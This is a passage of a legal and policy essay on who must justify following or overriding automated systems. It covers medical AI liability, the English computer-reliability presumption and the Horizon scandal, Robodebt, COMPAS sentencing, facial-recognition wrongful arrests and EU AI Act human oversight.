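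Berz argues that a better average record cannot by itself create a duty to follow an AI. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient, and it may do worse for people who were rare in its training data. In Berz's view, a doctor should have to answer for departing from a system's advice only if the system has regulatory approval, suits the patient and is endorsed by an authoritative body, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. In England, the endorsement might come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose guidelines courts already treat as evidence of good practice.

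If these conditions hold, Berz accepts that doctors who reject the AI's advice should have to give a reasoned explanation, as they already do when they depart from a clinical guideline. Rejecting the advice would not be negligent in itself. A doctor who decides against using an endorsed system would also have to explain why. She could say that the patient fell outside the group the system was designed for, but general unease would not be enough. Berz also wants doctors to record how they accepted, modified or set aside an AI's output, so doctors who follow the advice would leave a record too.

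This rule seems better than one based on average accuracy, because it depends on the individual case. The point about individual skill is weaker than it looks, because doctors who override an AI will usually believe they are among the better ones, and in one American city nine in ten bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they departed from it. Asking for facts about the patient is a more reliable way to judge a departure than asking how confident or experienced the doctor is.

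### What average accuracy leaves open

Even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Berz gives the example of routine mammograms for a group of women, 1% of whom have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who don't, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

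The same arithmetic applies to an AI. Even if it had a better overall record than any radiologist, a radiologist who dismissed one of its flags would probably be right that the patient did not have cancer. The dismissal would still be unwise, since a 9% chance of cancer justifies another test. Whether the radiologist was careless depends on what the scan showed and how much a follow-up would have burdened the patient, neither of which can be learned from the AI's overall record.

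*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives an idea of how often such disagreements arise in emergency examinations for brain bleeds. At least one of two radiologists or three AI systems suspected a bleed in 385 of the 3,902 examinations, but 209 of those 385 had none. The AI systems found 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, 8 of which the second radiologist had missed too.

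A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm gives nobody a reason to sue, so courts almost always see departures from an AI's advice that went wrong. Jurors who do not know how many false alarms the radiologist dealt with that month may well think that ignoring the AI was reckless. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

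### How liability discourages good departures

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being held liable once harm has occurred. A departure that makes harm much less likely can therefore lower the doctor's legal risk, even if it makes liability more likely when harm does occur. The brain-bleed verdicts allow a rough estimate of how much the departure must reduce the chance of harm to do so.

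Suppose that following an AI's advice would harm 10 of every 100 patients and departing from it would harm 8. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and that jurors side with the patient 50% of the time if the doctor agreed with the AI and 72.9% of the time if not. The doctor would then lose 5 cases by following the advice and about 5.8 by departing from it, even though departing is better for patients. Departing would be legally safer only if it reduced harm by more than about 31%.

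Telling jurors the AI's error rates lowers the percentages to 34% and 48.8%, so doctors lose fewer cases whether they follow the AI or depart from it. The relative risk barely changes, and a departure still has to reduce harm by about 30% to be the legally safer choice. These figures come from a single invented case, and real disputes mostly settle. Still, lawyers negotiate settlements with likely verdicts in mind, and hospitals and insurers may write their policies the same way.

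Legal pressure falls mainly on the doctor who dismisses an AI's flag, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's example of the skipped test. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find them. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Doctors' caution then leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients.

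Doctors describe this pressure. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists looking for weak spots in brain arteries said the legal implications made it difficult not to follow up on findings the AI had flagged. They also recognized that a false alarm could lead to an invasive procedure, which could cause complications. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position if a patient came to harm after their assessment had differed from an AI's. Neither study measures how often such worries change a decision.

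Froomkin and colleagues consider a narrow exception to malpractice law to protect doctors who rightly depart from an AI's advice. Overruling the AI would count as negligence only if the mistake was gross, while failing to overrule it when necessary would remain ordinary negligence. This would reverse the usual burden, but they expect that doctors would then override correct advice too often and that patients harmed as a result would seldom have a claim.

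Froomkin and colleagues prefer to define the standard of care as an AI together with meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not win simply by showing that the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, but the doctor would still have to show that the decision was appropriate on the facts. This standard would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the AI and the doctor. It also leaves "meaningful" undefined, and Froomkin and colleagues would let courts define it case by case.

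## English courts: the presumption that a computer was working properly

In a malpractice trial, the patient has to prove negligence, whatever a computer recommended. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, but since 2000 the courts have presumed that any computer that produced its evidence was working properly. Before that, the party using a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly.

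The change mattered most to people who ran post offices. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, calculated how much money a branch should hold. This figure was an estimate of a fact, not a recommendation, and managers, prosecutors and juries deferred to it.

### Section 69 and its repeal

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence only if the party met two conditions (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). The party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

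This burden was lighter than it sounds. In *Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for the shop's tills and held that an expert would rarely be necessary. Section 69 could also lead judges to exclude evidence over an irrelevant fault. In one drink-driving case, judges threw out a breath test because the machine's clock was wrong by more than an hour, though the clock did not affect the alcohol reading. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1997.

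The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed abolishing section 69 in 1995 and recommended abolition in 1997 (Christie, 2023). It argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, which section 69 did not address. Computers were also becoming too complex to certify easily, and a party with a printout from someone else's computer often could not show that the computer had worked properly. Without section 69, courts could rely on an old presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers, are in working order. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, discusses the presumption's origin and proper limits.

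The claim about obvious errors was the weak point, because software can work for years and fail only when a user does a few ordinary things in an unusual order. At one Scottish branch, Horizon's screen froze while a clerk was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed "enter" several times, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was questionable from the start because the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong.

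Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000, and enacted nothing in its place. In the debate in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, says this happened partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions.

The replacement rule is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court treats something as true until the other side brings enough evidence against it. A legislature can also apply a presumption to the organisation that uses a system, as Colorado did in 2026, but the English presumption favours whoever produces the computer record. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the burden shifts back to the prosecution to prove that it was. She doesn't have to prove that the computer was wrong, but she does need some initial evidence, which is easy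 to find if she can see inside the system and close to impossible if she can't.

### The prosecution of Seema Misra

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as independent contractors. The Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu built and operated, across its branches in 1999. The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters itself, so it investigated its own losses, chose the charges and decided what evidence to hand over.

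Seema Misra took over the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own total. If Horizon calculated that the branch should hold £50,000 and she counted £47,000, Horizon reported a shortfall of £3,000. She could pay the difference herself or accept it as a debt. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, so a sub-postmaster who disagreed had to call a helpline. The branch could not start the next period until the accounts balanced.

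Many sub-postmasters balanced their accounts by entering a false cash figure, hoping that the error would correct itself. Misra did so too. When auditors came in 2008, Horizon showed her branch to be about £74,000 short, and the Post Office charged her with stealing the money. She denied theft but later pleaded guilty to false accounting.

At her trial in October 2010, the judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken anything. The prosecution relied on the shortfall and on the false figures she had used to hide it. To answer this, she had to suggest another way the money could have gone missing from the accounts. Her lawyers hired a computer expert, who could describe how such systems fail in general but needed Fujitsu's records to look for failures at West Byfleet. The lawyers asked for those records repeatedly, but much of the material did not arrive, and judges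 refused to halt the case.

A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence that Horizon was reliable. Shortly before the trial, he had written a note about a bug that had corrupted the accounts of dozens of branches. Post Office lawyers had received the note, but nobody gave it to Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted Misra of theft. On her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant, the judge sent her to prison for 15 months.

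The Post Office often argued that Horizon must be reliable because it handled so many transactions without trouble. That argument confuses how often the system fails with how often a large shortfall is the system's fault. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts twelve times a year, and a bug creates a large false shortfall once in every 5,000 closings. Horizon would then be right 99.98% of the time and still produce about 29 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters actually stole comparable sums 30 times a year, nearly half of the large shortfalls would be false. (The failure and theft rates are invented.)

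Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, lost a civil case against the Post Office in 2007 after the judge held that he had to prove his signed accounts wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and faced a costs bill of about £321,000. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* cites both cases to show how hard the presumption is to rebut.

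### How the convictions fell

Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, while the Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions. The lower figure roughly matches the number of cases the Post Office brought itself, and the higher one includes cases brought by other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service.

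It took a civil lawsuit by 555 people to overcome the Post Office's resistance and obtain Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of internal fault reports. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Misra could not have paid for such a case. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* puts the Post Office's spending on it at more than £100 million. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, and their lawyers and funders took most of it.

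In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including hers. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable accounting system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred. The court dismissed three other appeals because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

Hundreds of people had still not appealed, and some no longer trusted the courts enough to try. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 therefore quashed convictions in bulk for theft, false accounting and similar offences in branches that used Horizon in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament had moved from presuming that the computer was right to acting as if it had been wrong in every case the Act covered, so nobody had to show that a bug had caused their own shortfall. Ministers accepted that this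 would clear some guilty people, and they required anyone claiming compensation under the scheme to sign a statement of innocence.

### The presumption and the hidden evidence

The Ministry of Justice blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop anyone from misleading a court. The 2021 judgment supports this view, because it rests on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose evidence. If the lawyers had handed over the engineer's note, Misra would have had evidence to rebut the presumption. The prosecution would then have had to prove that Horizon was working at West Byfleet.

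Section 69 also protected people less than some of its supporters imply. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the Lords in February 2026 about a Northumberland postmistress who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Some sub-postmasters in the 1990s used Capture, an earlier program that also had faults. The first Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal also dates from 1998. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing that appeal, Beamish said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

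After the repeal of section 69, Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements with a standard paragraph that closely followed its wording, stating that the system had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the records. They would presumably have signed the same paragraph if the law had still required it.

The presumption did its damage less directly, by allowing the Post Office to bring a case without checking whether Horizon had worked at the defendant's branch and by making requests for error logs look speculative. Defendants needed the logs to identify a fault, but had trouble getting them unless they had already identified one. Judges often refuse such requests when computer evidence is in dispute, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020), which experts wrote at the Ministry's request.

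The presumption may also have encouraged guilty pleas. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, so no jury considered whether Horizon was to blame. A lawyer advising a defendant in her position would have had to warn that the court would start by presuming the computer was right. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working.

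Misra had an expert and disputed that the computer was working properly, so the hidden evidence probably contributed more to her conviction than the presumption did. The presumption may have mattered more for people who pleaded guilty or had no expert. Its effect is hard to judge more precisely because so few defendants faced it with full disclosure.

### Proposals for reform

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program. This would exclude material that a device merely captures or records, including text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Breathalyser readouts seem to belong with the evidence that software generates, since a breathalyser calculates an alcohol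 level from a measurement.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to restore section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in February 2026. She withdrew it and returned in March with a milder version, Amendment 21, which resembles one Arbuthnot proposed in 2024. The 2020 recommendations instead proposed starting with disclosure.

| Rule | Party relying on the record | Other side |
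|---|---|---|
| Section 69 | Must always show that the computer worked or that its faults did not matter | Need do nothing |
| Presumption since 2000 | Need do nothing until evidence of a fault appears | Must find evidence of a possible fault |
| Amendment 21 | Must satisfy the court that the evidence is reliable if there is a reasonable challenge | Must make a reasonable challenge |
| 2020 recommendations | Must disclose known errors, audits and changes to the system, and prove reliability if these reveal a problem | Can search that material for faults |

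The Law Society, which represents solicitors, also wants the party relying on a system to show that it works, through regular review and disclosure of the technical standards it meets. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) reject both section 69 and the presumption as outdated and propose a hierarchy of software evidence.

Governments of both parties have objected that computer evidence is everywhere, so changing the presumption would delay trials. In the February debate, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, answered earlier ministers that if computer evidence is so pervasive, the law can hardly exempt it from scrutiny. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister handling the bill, responded that restoring section 69 could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill", because it would cover text messages, vehicle licensing printouts,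 medical records and the police's list of past convictions. She accepted that defendants find it extremely difficult to prove a computer faulty, and she saw a stronger case for a rule limited to prosecutions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

In the March debate, Arbuthnot cited France and Germany, drawing on a letter from Levitt. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must pass formal tests before a court relies on its output. According to Parallel Parliament, he concluded that criminal justice in those countries has not come to a halt.

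The objection is a good one against section 69, which applied even when nobody doubted the record. It is much weaker against Amendment 21, because a text message that both sides accept as genuine would need no proof. But a defendant may need the error logs before they can make the reasonable challenge that Amendment 21 requires. Kidron asked in March how people could assert their case without proper access to the system. Disclosing the logs at the start would solve this problem, and a well-run organisation should already keep them.

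### The position in late 2026

Chakrabarti also withdrew Amendment 21, after Levitt indicated that she would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. The bill became law that spring without either amendment. By then, the government had spent about a year considering the responses to its call for evidence.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts concern compliance with existing law on hearsay and on computer output that depends on information a person supplied. Such rules can help when somebody typed in a wrong figure, but they would do less for a sub-postmaster who typed in the right figures and had a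 bug corrupt the result.

The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on October 5 and did not change the hearsay rules. In its *12 June 2026 minutes*, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption of computer reliability also comes from the common law, so procedural rules may be unable to change it either. It appears to have remained in force in late 2026.

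### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme placed a similar burden on people who had received welfare benefits. From 2015, the government compared the income they had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match, it often divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

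Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her income for the year averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, A$13,000 in all, and calculate a debt. To disprove the debt, she would have to produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier.

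The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence that sub-postmasters needed. Welfare recipients targeted by Robodebt needed records from former employers, but some employers had closed or would not help. Government staff had previously obtained such records themselves, using legal powers that an unemployed person lacks, and the scheme saved money largely by passing this work to the recipients.

A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It criticised the government for making recipients disprove debts that the government had not established. Under Australian law, a person owed a debt only if they had been overpaid based on their actual fortnightly income, which an average cannot show.

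Section 69 would have been little use against Robodebt. The computers were operating properly and divided correctly, but the officials who designed the scheme relied on a calculation that could not prove a debt existed. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one Robodebt debt had no valid basis, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. The following year it promised to refund about A$721 million that it had collected on 470,000 debts.

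## Risk scores and face matches that may not justify a decision alone

Robodebt's averages could not prove a debt on their own. Some courts and legislatures apply a similar idea in advance. They let officials consult a system's output but require independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not come from the output, before anyone acts on it. The burden of proof then falls on those who follow the system. How hard it is to meet depends on what counts as independent, and American judges and police have often accepted evidence that was not independent.

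### The COMPAS score in State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, Judge Scott Horne received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff manage offenders. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

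The same report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence was or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

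Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group of people instead of him, and that it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that Loomis could check the answers about his record that went into the score, such as his 12 arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading. The court reasoned that group data would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but that alongside other evidence the score gave the judge fuller information. It also found that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Judge Horne relied on gender.

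The court allowed judges to use COMPAS to find low-risk offenders who could be kept out of prison, to set the conditions of supervision, and to help assess whether someone could live safely in the community. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The first permitted use is hard to reconcile with the first prohibition, since keeping someone out of prison is a decision about whether to imprison them. Perhaps the court meant that a score can support a more lenient sentence but not a harsher one. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed".

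The court also required written warnings in every background report that includes COMPAS. They must state that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. They must also state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

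A judge who reads these warnings still does not know how far to discount a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also pointed out that the lawyers could answer few of the Supreme Court's questions about how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe. A trial judge with a page of warnings is unlikely to understand the tool better than the Supreme Court did.

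### Reasons supplied afterwards

Judges can almost always cite reasons for a sentence besides the score, at least the crime itself and the defendant's record. A judge who was swayed by the score can therefore satisfy the rule by listing those other reasons. Horne said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, although at sentencing he had named it as one of his reasons for refusing probation.

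Horne may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But nobody can check a statement about what a judge would have done, and the judge himself may not know. Wisconsin law also requires a defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. The judge has to give reasons, but a defendant who can only raise doubt about whether they were the real reasons loses.

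In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to tighten the rule by distinguishing between considering COMPAS, which is allowed, and relying on it, which is not. The distinction makes sense, but a transcript will rarely show which of the two a judge did.

The other reasons may also be less independent of the score than they look. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which Horne cited separately. When he said the score "reinforced" his view of Loomis's prospects, much of that support came from counting the same record twice. The seriousness of the crime was a separate ground, but it is a different matter from how likely someone is to reoffend.

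A stricter rule would require judges to write down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before they see the score. The record would then show whether the score had changed anything. The radiologist who first read the brain scan without the AI followed the same order, and mock jurors gave the radiologist credit for it.

No published study appears to compare Wisconsin sentences, or judges' explanations of them, before and after the ruling. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges also see risk scores at sentencing, and found that the scores lengthened sentences for people rated high-risk and shortened them for people rated low-risk. This is a reason to doubt that scores generally just confirm what judges have already decided.

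### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Police facial recognition software compares a face, usually from a security camera still, with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. It can return matches even when the offender is not in the database, in which case they are all wrong. Most police policies therefore treat a match only as a lead to investigate.

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A state police examiner picked Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates returned by face recognition software. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her testimony that she "loved" the thickness of his lips and the way his facial hair grew. Detroit police then showed six photographs, including his, to a store employee who had not been there during the theft and had only watched the video. The employee chose Williams, and police arrested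 him in January 2020.

In 2019 Detroit adopted a policy that a face match could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The city's police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Police could satisfy the policy by adding a line-up, and according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, line-ups built from matches led to every wrongful arrest the technology has caused in Detroit.

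The city settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting stricter rules, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on a match and a line-up identification alone; they also need independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records. Before police hold a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the offender in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.

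The settlement also requires two commanders to approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. Detectives must attach a report on the match to any warrant request, including the original image and anything that made it unreliable, such as poor light. Violations count as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, either side can ask the court to enforce the agreement.

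The approval form has boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records, "witness statements" and "other" evidence. Its one weak point is that an investigator could tick "witness statements" because of a line-up, completing the form but breaking the rule it is meant to enforce. The commanders therefore have to read the evidence that the ticked box refers to.

### Why a line-up does not confirm a match

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the man the software found is the offender. In 100 such cases, 20 of the men are guilty and 80 are innocent. Suppose also that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Witnesses would then pick 12 guilty men and 8 innocent ones, so an identification would raise the chance of guilt from 20% to 60%.

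But the software chose these 80 innocent men because they look like the offender. If witnesses pick such lookalikes 50% of the time, they will identify 40 innocent men along with the 12 guilty ones. The chance that an identified man is guilty is then 23%, barely higher than before the identification. (All these rates are invented.) Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way.

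The other photographs in the line-up can make things worse. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which explains that police choose these photographs for their resemblance to the suspect, not to the real offender. The suspect may then be the only person in the line-up whom the software selected for looking like the man on the video.

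One test of whether evidence is independent of a face match is whether an innocent lookalike would probably produce it too. A witness would probably pick him from a line-up, and a detective comparing his photograph with the video would probably agree with the software. But he would be no more likely than anyone else to have left his fingerprints at the scene or to have had his phone connect to a nearby mast.

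By this test, the Detroit rules do little to improve the line-up itself. They forbid police from using the photograph the software found, but a different photograph of the same man shows the same face. The main protection is the requirement that police have other evidence.

### Compliance in Detroit

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that they ran 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, one of which produced a lead. The department credits the new rules for the decline, which is plausible because a detective who must find independent evidence anyway has less to gain from a search. But the stricter line-up rules took effect in August 2024, and the yearly totals do not show how much of the 2024 decline came before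 then.

Fewer searches do not prove that police followed the rules in the remaining ones. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how many searches led to an arrest. The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed matches from 2017 to August 2023, to find any that lacked independent evidence. The department confirmed that the audit was finished but could not immediately provide its findings.

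Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 people across the country who are publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match. The list includes no Detroit arrest later than Woodruff's, which is encouraging, though such cases often take years to come to light. No one seems to have measured how many crimes went unsolved because police ran fewer searches.

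### Departments that ignored their own rules

The Post obtained records from 23 police departments that were detailed enough to show what they did after a face match. Fifteen had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies, which shows that a written rule often fails to prevent such arrests. The finding does not mean that two thirds of arrests after a match are unsupported, because the 23 departments were not a random sample and one such arrest was enough to put a department among the 15.

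One of the 15 was Florence, Kentucky, where police had made four such arrests. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense. In January 2025, police in Florida arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on a Florence detective's complaint about a bad check. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective had matched a face from the bank's cameras to an old police photograph of Osorio, and that Osorio was at work in Nebraska when someone presented the check. Under the department's policy, a match could not establish probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires, without further investigation.

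Osorio sued, and in November 2026 federal judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true.

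Judges are supposed to catch weak warrant applications, but they see only what the police show them. The detective in Florence wrote that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools". In St. Louis, the complaint against Christopher Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail, stated only that he "has been identified". A judge who doesn't know about a match cannot ask what other evidence supports it, so vague wording can relieve the police of any need to justify relying on it. Detroit addresses this by requiring detectives to attach the match report.

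Without such a rule, the defendant has to expose the gap. In an Ohio case involving facial recognition, a trial judge threw out evidence from a search. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* reports that an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2025. The trial judge had not determined whether the police had made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of their application was enough to justify the search.

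Police outside Detroit have also continued to use line-ups in place of independent evidence. Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, was arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant there. According to WUWF's *An AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), the warrant rested on a "93%" match and an employee who picked his photograph. The percentage measures how similar two images are, not the chance that he was guilty. Dillon's lawyers allege in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) that the police left out a license plate records search that found no sign of his cars in the area.

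The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had run the search, said he would throw out any officer who brought him a face match as probable cause. His office later had Jalil Richardson arrested in North Carolina based on an 85% match and line-ups shown to a witness and the witness's brother. Reason reports that Richardson spent 86 days in custody, although time cards showed he had been at work 400 miles away. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor.

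Better software would not prevent all of these arrests. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man whom the software correctly identified from photographs sent to an undercover officer posing as a child, but an impersonator had taken the photographs from the internet. In Miami, police correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent them footage of the wrong customer. Requiring independent evidence can catch such errors, where the match is right but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

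Officials have assigned blame differently after arrests prompted by face matches. An officer in Reno, Nevada, took full responsibility for a wrongful arrest and testified that the match had needed corroboration and had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who was jailed for months, is suing Fargo, North Dakota. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city admits it had no written policy or training on facial recognition but argues that any fault lies with Lipps or with others it does not control.

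Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has enacted a protection similar to Detroit's, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. A statute applies even to departments that would not have adopted such a rule themselves, though a judge still has to learn that there was a match.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem mainly through system design. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. In any particular case, they must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

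Article 14 guarantees the power to reject a system's output, but it does not settle who must give reasons. Home Office officials can reject any IPIC recommendation, but they have to give an explanation only when they do. An employer could comply with Article 14 on paper and still question everyone who rejects an output. The Article does not require reasons for following an output, or specify what evidence would show independent review, as Colorado's 2026 rules do for hiring.

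Article 14 also names automation bias. The supplier must provide the system in a way that enables reviewers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This duty does not require reviewers to prove that they avoided the bias.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a stranger's face. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

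A much larger exception allows EU or national lawmakers to waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to someone's detention in these fields.

A second person is also a weaker safeguard than independent evidence. Suppose 30 of 100 false matches look so much like the offender that anyone would confirm them, and a checker wrongly confirms one in ten of the other 70. One checker would let through 37 false matches, and two working separately would let through about 31, because the second checker catches most of the careless mistakes but none of the close resemblances. Detroit requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve a match before it even becomes a lead.

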